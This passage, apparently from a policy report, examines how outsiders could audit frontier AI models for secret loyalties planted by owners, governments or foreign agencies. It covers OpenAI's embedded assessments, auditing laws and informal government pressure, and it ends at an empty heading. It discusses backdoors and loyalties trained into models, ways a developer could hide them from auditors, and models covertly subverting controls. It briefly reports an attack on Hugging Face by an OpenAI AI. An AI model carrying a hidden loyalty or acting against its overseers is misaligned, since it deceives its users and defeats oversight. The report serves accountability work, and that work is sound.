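The audit level needed to search for a secret loyalty depends on who is suspected of planting it. If the suspect is a foreign agency or a rogue engineer, the company is a victim and should want the auditors to succeed. An AAL-2 audit might then be enough if the auditors could read the post-training data, see who had changed it, and retrain a copy of the model.

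If the suspect is the company's owner, only AAL-4 looks adequate. A company that had planted a loyalty in its model could leave the incriminating examples out of the record and still answer all the auditors' questions. The auditors would have to check the record against the weights, and most methods for doing so either exist only as designs or have worked only on small models. So the level the paper recommends for the near future would suit an honest developer, but outsiders cannot know beforehand whether the developer is honest.

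*Frontier AI Auditing* defines its audits as verifying a company's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. It recommends that auditors look beyond public products to internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, all of which would help to catch an insider. But if a company has never claimed that its models are free of secret loyalties, and no standard requires it to check, an auditor could complete the audit without looking for any.

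### What OpenAI has granted

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026 Anthropic went further and pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Nine days later the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper co-written by Stephen Casper on how such arrangements should work. It recommends that the assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and that they have clear ways to escalate a concern. OpenAI then published its own wishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, which include time to fix problems before publication.

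In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
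| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, no fee |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is far more access than auditors had in 2024. METR's part is especially relevant to hidden influence, because proof of training data can't cover reinforcement learning. A loyalty trained in at that stage would leave traces in the checkpoints and transcripts that METR is allowed to sample. METR also sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

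Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access its staff get is not comparable to "employee-level" access. They may use a few models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff that Transluce sends.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree that the programme falls short of the promise.

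Apollo's assignment comes closest to a search for secret loyalties. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert controls on itself or its successors, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Such a study might well detect a loyalty to a foreign government.

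The study might not cover a loyalty that OpenAI's own leaders had ordered, because OpenAI frames the question as whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that served its owner as instructed would be carrying out those intentions. Nobody has produced evidence of such an order at OpenAI. But claim D covers every undisclosed principal, including the owner, and the study doesn't set out to test that part of the claim.

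### What the assessors may publish

The assessors' reports matter to the public only as far as the assessors can publish them. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the published version, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also raise disagreements.

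Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that an official had phoned to ask for softer answers about a minister. That would be evidence against claim E, that no outside body has pressured the developer. OpenAI could decline to attest to the claim. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

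The rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be mistaken and a company has a fair interest in keeping gossip out of an audit report. But the rule would do less harm if assessors could take engineers' statements to a body outside the company.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if even some of their former colleagues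 did become afraid, the assessors who arrived in November would have heard less from them.

### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

The arrangement with Apollo had problems within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

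OpenAI rejects the charge. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment.

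Chen's reply doesn't rule out that the first stage was as narrow as Meinke described. The word "initial" may be important, because OpenAI's announcement had divided Apollo's work into two stages, and the company may have planned to start small and add more later. But for the first stage it had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and researchers to explain them, which is hard to fit into one part of one model's training.

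By 5 December OpenAI and Apollo had not settled the matter, and Apollo may still get what it expected. Whoever is right, OpenAI could narrow the audit without breaking any law. Apollo responded by complaining in public, which it could do because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An auditor that had signed away that right would have had to resign or publish a report on whatever it was allowed to see.

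### What developers have to show

Faisal reports that OpenAI has opposed government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI offers assessments like Apollo's as the alternative. Several governments have nevertheless begun to write audits into law. Their rules mostly address catastrophes, such as biological weapons or an AI that escapes control, and few provisions cover hidden influence.

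| Measure | Status | What outsiders get | Is hidden influence covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model | Not by name |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions | Partly, as harmful manipulation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | An independent audit every year | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
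| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding | Standards for auditors and a state register | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Binding on a state commission | Recommendations on licensing auditors | Undecided |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor at each of six companies | Not by name |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | Depends on what counts as dangerous |

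The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the law, or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission can request source code as well as black-box access. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under the Code, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

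The Code names four risks that signatories must always consider. Three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion or deception. A chatbot secretly trained to sway voters would seem to fit this description, but one that ranks a certain firm's radios slightly too high probably wouldn't. Evaluators who test how persuasive a model can be may also never check whether it already favours anyone.

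The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The Illinois law, the strictest, requires a yearly audit and sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The law concerns catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor checking a company's security might find that too many employees can alter the post-training data, which would be useful to know, but the law gives that auditor no obvious reason to read the data for signs of favouritism.

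California has started by regulating auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to draft standards, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's register from offering or conducting an AI audit. The registration requirement should keep out firms that sell easy certificates, but it could also cause problems for university researchers who test models for political bias, depending on what the state counts as an audit. Because the standards are not yet settled, California is probably the easiest place in the US to get a check for secret loyalties included in audits.

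**The White House accord.** SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026, when it contained four commitments and no deadlines. The White House added them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

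Companies face no penalty for missing a date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments don't set a level of access either, so a company could meet them by hiring a firm to do a black-box test. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates, and the Director's agencies are among the bodies whose influence a foreign customer would most want an auditor to rule out.

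*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three congressional proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

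Evaluators who work on site with legal authority could require what Apollo has to negotiate for. Liability for unintended actions fits hidden influence less well, because a model with a planted loyalty acts as somebody intended, and the person harmed is often the developer's own customer.

One American body, CAISI, does have hidden influence in its remit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) quotes its 2025 mandate, which includes evaluating "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" and the possibility of backdoors. That explains its tests of DeepSeek and Kimi. The wording doesn't cover influence that an American company or the American government has put into an American model.

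### What deep access costs, and how to limit the cost

Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards, and every auditor with a copy is another target. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and an auditor may work for a competitor next year. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and list seven risks of letting auditors in:

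- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the audit has ended

An intelligence service could try to plant a loyalty in a model through an auditor, who has a legitimate reason to retrain the model and examine its data. Auditors should therefore experiment only on copies, and the developer should check that the original's hash is the same before and after their visit.

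The simplest way to prevent theft of the weights is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and auditors send in their analyses to run there. Auditors can still use every technique in the paper's comparison except copying the weights. However, the developer can see what they run, which is a problem if the developer is under suspicion. An enclave like the one in AVERI's pilot could keep both sides' material secret, but only for models that fit the hardware.

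Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms for research, and contracts like those that protect confidential material in other audited industries. OpenAI's pilot combines the two. Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises with devices OpenAI supplies, and the company's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The GovAI paper argues that deeper access is safer on site, where the developer can apply stronger security controls than it could to a remote auditor.

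Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar computer security principles, such as giving auditors only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. This works well for a test of hacking skills, where everyone knows in advance what is involved, but badly for a search for a secret loyalty, because the auditors don't know which training files matter until they have looked. A company that makes them justify every request can also steer them away from the right file without refusing outright. For this kind of search, it makes more sense to let a few vetted people read everything in a closed room and to strictly control what they take out.

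Strict control over what auditors can disclose also has a drawback, because the public sees a conclusion without the evidence and has to trust the people who had access. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a report would not reveal OpenAI's secrets. If the auditors had asked for the post-training data and been refused, a ministry deciding whether to rely on the model could at least see that.

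Audits delay a release less if auditors work during development instead of waiting until the end. How often to repeat the audit is a harder question. A company that releases a new model every two months will have replaced the audited one several times before its next annual audit in Illinois. An auditor who stays with the company can examine each version during development, which is the main practical argument for GovAI's continuous assessments.

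Apollo's team of six spent four months, or 24 person-months, on four questions at one company. Keeping a team of that size at all six companies in the accord would take 36 people, a trivial expense for firms this large. Finding those people is harder, because they have to pass security checks, have no stake in the outcome and understand how companies train frontier models, and the developers hire from the same small pool. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo.

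*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, and warns that audits could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. The accord makes box-ticking more likely in the short run, because it gave companies four weeks to hire an auditor and set no standard for the auditor's quality.

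## Who can check for influence by governments and owners

Claim E, that no outside body has pressed the developer to shape its model, can't be settled from a company's files alone. It depends on what people said to one another and what they expected to happen if they refused. Governments and owners have little reason to want it tested, since they might have done the pressing.

### Pressure without an order

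A US administration can reward or punish an AI developer in many ways, and *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, mentions several. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, made deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for chips that developers need. Security officials decide which products agencies may buy, and antitrust officials decide which companies to investigate.

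These officials can influence a model's answers without mentioning them. As the foundation notes, companies in every heavily regulated industry learn to anticipate what their regulator wants. Suppose a developer is waiting for a security clearance, and its staff must choose between two sets of training examples about the president's economic record. They pick the gentler set because they know who decides on the clearance. Nobody has given an order, made a request or tampered with a file. Claim E would be literally true, but the model would still lean towards the president.

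Owners have less need of such levers, because they can instruct the staff and dismiss those who object. Investors and suppliers usually can't give orders, but a developer that needs their money or chips for its next model has reason to keep them happy. Some could also prompt the government to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Companies ought to report such flaws, and nothing suggests that Amazon acted improperly, but a less scrupulous investor could use such a report to put pressure on a developer.

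### Rules about what a model may say

The US government has openly stated some of what it wants from AI models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), a White House executive order, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing its system prompt, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the violation must pay for the model's removal.

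The disclosure rule would help anyone looking for hidden influence. But the only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a vendor can guess which kind of slant would lose it a contract and which might be accepted. Developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a change made for federal buyers could also reach users in other countries who don't know about the order.

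*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a model card. Agencies may also ask about the system prompt, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The last question comes close to asking for claim E, but it leaves out the government with the most power over American developers. OMB could close much of the gap by deleting the exception. Vendors would still supply the answers, and Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting them evaluate themselves.

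A draft contract clause that GSA circulated in March 2026 went further. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), it would have let the government use AI systems for any lawful purpose and forbidden the systems to refuse requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Companies were able to object because GSA had put its demands in writing and asked for comments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June revision dropped the broad licence and the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the neutrality requirement.

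### Control over who may use a model

A government can also control who may use a model and when, without changing how the model behaves. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

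On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label.

Two courts have since judged these events differently. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its argument that it could not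 trust the company.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one indefinitely. Anthropic's good intentions did not change the result. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil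 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems shouldn't have a private veto over lawful operations. But the California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and objected instead to the much broader penalties.

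Under the appeals court's reasoning, the difficulty of proving claim D also counts against developers. No company can prove that its next version will contain nothing unwanted, so a government could use the fear of unwanted content to exclude almost any supplier. If it excludes only those that refuse its terms, other suppliers learn that they could be excluded for refusing too.

### The models that disappeared and came back

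The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, calls on officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government would also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention a model's political answers.

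Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but as a result the whole public lost access until 1 July. Transformer objects that officials made the decision without a formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that, given the earlier dispute, outsiders could hardly tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

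On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. This seems a fair description of the incentives, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor.

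The Trump administration finished its AI testing framework in early August and has kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define which ones are advanced enough to count. Fortune (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details, and Axios reported in September that even those companies were largely relying on memory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House says that some tests may involve classified information and that it doesn't have to broadcast everything else (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*,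 2026).

There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide who takes part, what legal authority the government relies on, or what it may ask a company to change.

None of these events is evidence that an official changed a model's answers. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms, and the Commerce Department and the White House affected who could use a model and when. But an official who can delay a release could use that power to bargain for a change in the model's behaviour. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly requiring developers to meet demands about content before a release. It gives no example, but outsiders can't rule this out because the framework is secret.

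### Why informal pressure is hard to challenge in court

During the pandemic, officials in the Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Officials also publicly raised the possibility of antitrust action and changes to the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. Two lower courts found that this pressure probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion.

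In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings without deciding whether there had been coercion. It held that the people and states suing lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case. The plaintiffs hadn't sufficiently linked the platforms' treatment of their posts to the officials' pressure, since the platforms had their own policies and motives. They also hadn't shown that the same thing was likely to happen to them again.

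Someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot would be in a weaker position than someone whose posts disappear, who can at least see that something has happened. The chatbot's user would have to notice the slant, show that it came from the developer and not from ordinary web text, and connect the developer's choice to a particular official. The developer could supply the missing evidence, but it has little reason to sue if it gave in to keep a contract.

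Anthropic could sue because it had refused and the government had punished it in public. Even then, the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found retaliation for the company's speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

Formal rules are easier to challenge than informal requests. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without a legal basis. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating what the documents setting out a model's values say would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official who wants a model to answer differently therefore has good reason to ask informally.

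### When the evaluator is an interested party

The Foundation for American Innovation thinks that executive agencies have every reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign government, but none to look for loyalty to the executive itself. It also argues that a government with enough access to check a model for hidden loyalties can shape the model too.

An evaluator can influence a model without editing its weights. Suppose an agency tests a model and tells the developer which answers it regards as failures. The developer needs the agency's approval, so it retrains the model until it passes. If the agency counted harsh answers about the president as failures, it has made the model more favourable to the president, and it can truthfully report that the model passed. Making evaluators work on copies would prevent them from secretly editing the original, but it wouldn't prevent them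 from influencing the model through the developer.

Publishing the tests and results would let others notice such a pattern. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order.

The foundation has taken a side in this area by filing a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. But its argument applies to any administration, and its main example of pressure comes from the Biden years.

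### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The foundation proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

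A president would find it harder to control an evaluator in the legislative branch than another independent agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

But such a body could do less with what it found. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove, in that case the head of the GAO. The evaluator could investigate and report, but another body would probably have to order a developer to fix a model or stop selling it. Also, when the president's party controls Congress, congressional leaders may not welcome a finding against the president, and they help set the evaluator's budget.

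The foundation suggests that regular audits would let a developer truthfully tell an official that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty without detection. Current audits miss too many hidden behaviours for that claim to be true. Even if detection isn't certain, the risk of exposure might still deter an official who would lose office over it.

Testing would also do little to check claim E itself. To find out whether an official had phoned the company, the evaluator would need the power to demand correspondence and to question officials and employees under oath. Congress could grant these powers by law, and they might be more useful than better tests.

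### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Checking for influence by a developer's owner is difficult for a more familiar reason, since the company being audited usually chooses the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining independence or saying how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the main risks out of the audit. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but both dangers are real. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to ask whether the owner has given secret instructions.

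The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pool fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor therefore couldn't win more work by pleasing a company it audits. This would deal well with influence by owners if all the important developers joined, but a company with something to hide could stay out.

The system would guard less well against government influence, because whoever ran the clearinghouse would decide who may audit and who audits whom. The federation wants Congress to protect the role of federal agencies in this system, but the court decisions it worries about could also expose the clearinghouse to pressure from the president. Assigning accredited auditors by lottery would remove some of the clearinghouse's power, though the officials who accredit them could still exclude a critic.

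Auditors can have ties to a company without taking its money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has worked extensively on AI risks. METR says it takes no money from leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

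Those answers deal with payment and timing, but developers and auditors still hire from the same small pool of people. A rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the best investigators. It seems more practical to publish the ties, keep investigators off cases involving a spouse or recent employer, and have a second team without those ties repeat the important checks.

### Evaluators with opposing interests

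No single evaluator has a good reason to look for everyone's influence, so it helps to ask who would gain by finding each kind:

| Suspected source of influence | Who has reason to look for it | Who has reason to overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's owner | Government agencies, large customers | Auditors whom the company chooses and pays |
| The US president or an executive agency | Political opponents in Congress, foreign evaluators | Executive agencies, developers that want federal contracts |
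| Leaders of Congress | Executive agencies, the other party | An evaluator that depends on them for money |
| A foreign government | US agencies, usually the developer | That government's own evaluators |

Evaluators from several countries could cover more of these cases than any one body. A team from Brazil, Japan and the US, for example, would be unlikely to all want to hide a model's loyalty to the US government. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has run its own questions on Google's Gemini in AVERI's double-blind pilot, so a foreign public body can test a closed American model without receiving the weights.

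Searching for a carefully hidden loyalty takes deeper access, and each additional government given that access would have a chance to steal the model. The US government might also forbid the arrangement, since it has used export controls to keep foreigners from using a model at all. Curi reports that Elon Musk has proposed having American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would search hard for faults but would also have a reason to exaggerate them, so they would need to publish evidence that others could check.

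### Witnesses and logs of requests

The best evidence of pressure may come from an employee who received the request. If that employee told one of OpenAI's current assessors, the assessor might be unable to publish the account. The employee therefore needs another place to report it and protection from dismissal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. It would probably not cover a report that someone had asked for gentler answers about a minister. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports of secret attempts to shape a model's behaviour, and name a body outside both the company and the executive branch to receive them. Someone who revealed a classified request could still face prosecution unless the law also provided a secure channel to Congress.

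Developers could also publish a log of government requests, as large internet companies have long done for demands to remove content. Each entry would give the agency, the date, the request and the developer's response. The log should list requests about availability, such as delaying a launch, separately from requests to change answers. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.6 was in effect one such entry, and it showed the public that the government had limited a release.

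Outsiders now have to ask the government for this information. In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the testing framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review. A log that developers had to update within days would give outsiders the information much sooner than a lawsuit.

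A developer could leave an embarrassing request out of its log, and a secrecy order could force it to. Agencies could keep their own logs, so that an inspector could compare them with the developer's and ask about any request missing from either. Senior executives could also regularly sign a statement that the developer's log was complete, which would expose them to legal risk if they lied. But neither check would detect a developer softening its model's answers because it had guessed what an official wanted, since there would be no request to log.

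## What sovereign AI development requires

A ministry in Portugal or Kenya can't make American agencies log their requests to OpenAI, but it can try to rely less on models that a foreign government can influence. This is much of the appeal of sovereign AI, though people use the term for very different things, some of which have little to do with hidden influence.

### Control and evidence

*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes "harder" from "softer" notions of sovereignty. On the harder view, a country makes every component of its AI at home, which almost no country can afford. On the softer view, a government buys abroad but keeps some strategic control over its suppliers. According to the article, the softer approach can create a false sense of security because the suppliers keep their leverage.

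Most other definitions fall between the two. The World Economic Forum's is about reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing domestic capabilities. IBM's covers companies as well as nations and is about their capacity to control their own systems. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that quotes both, thinks policymakers need a language for "partial sovereignty" because countries mix domestic and foreign parts. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the subject into four pillars: data, computing power, models and norms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adds that a country's position on each pillar can range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers.

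*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access. Operational sovereignty is the ability to observe what a system does, decide what it should do, and carry out that decision. A government can own a data centre outright and still not know what the software in it has been trained to favour.

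Even operational sovereignty concerns what the operator can see, which may be much more than the public can. A country could build every part of a model itself and still leave its citizens no way to tell whether the model favours the ruling party. Those citizens might be able to check more of a fully open foreign model, even though their country controls none of it. Sovereignty mainly determines whose permission a country needs, so evidence about hidden influence has to come from elsewhere, usually from published information about the model.

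Companies that sell AI technology have also shaped the idea of AI sovereignty. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) studies posts about sovereignty on Nvidia's corporate blog up to December 2025, along with material from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. It compares these companies to foreign oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East, and argues that they may distort sovereignty into something a government can achieve by buying technology.

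### From chips to staff

A country that wanted full control would have to make or run every layer in this table. The right-hand column lists the influence that remains if the country buys a layer abroad.

| Layer | What a foreign supplier could still do |
|---|---|
| Chips | Stop selling, or lose permission to sell; misuse the keys behind attestation |
| Energy and data centres | Cut off power or access; tamper with the machines |
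| Data | Pass on whatever its authors and filters put in or left out |
| Base model | Pass on a bias, censorship or a backdoor in the weights |
| Post-training | Decide what the assistant refuses and what it treats as neutral; plant a loyalty |
| Serving | Swap the model, add hidden instructions, or switch it off |
| Evaluation | Choose what to test and overlook its own government |
| Skilled staff | Leave, or act for another employer or state |

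*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that a compromised layer limits a country's control over all the layers above it. This is clearly true of supply. According to CSET, the US controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. American export controls on Nvidia's chips caused a long delay to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

A chip company would find it very hard to make a model prefer one maker of military radios over another, because nothing in a chip's arithmetic distinguishes between them. The company that does the post-training could do it with a few hundred examples. Someone who wants to shape what a model tells people can do so most easily through the data, the base model, the post-training or the serving. Post-training and serving are also far cheaper to do domestically than chip production. A government worried mainly about hidden influence would therefore start with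 those two, while one worried about being cut off would start with chips and power.

Evaluation and staff tend to get less attention than hardware. A country that has a foreign model's weights but nobody able to audit them can do little more to check the model for hidden influence than a customer who uses it through a website.

### Sovereignty for sale

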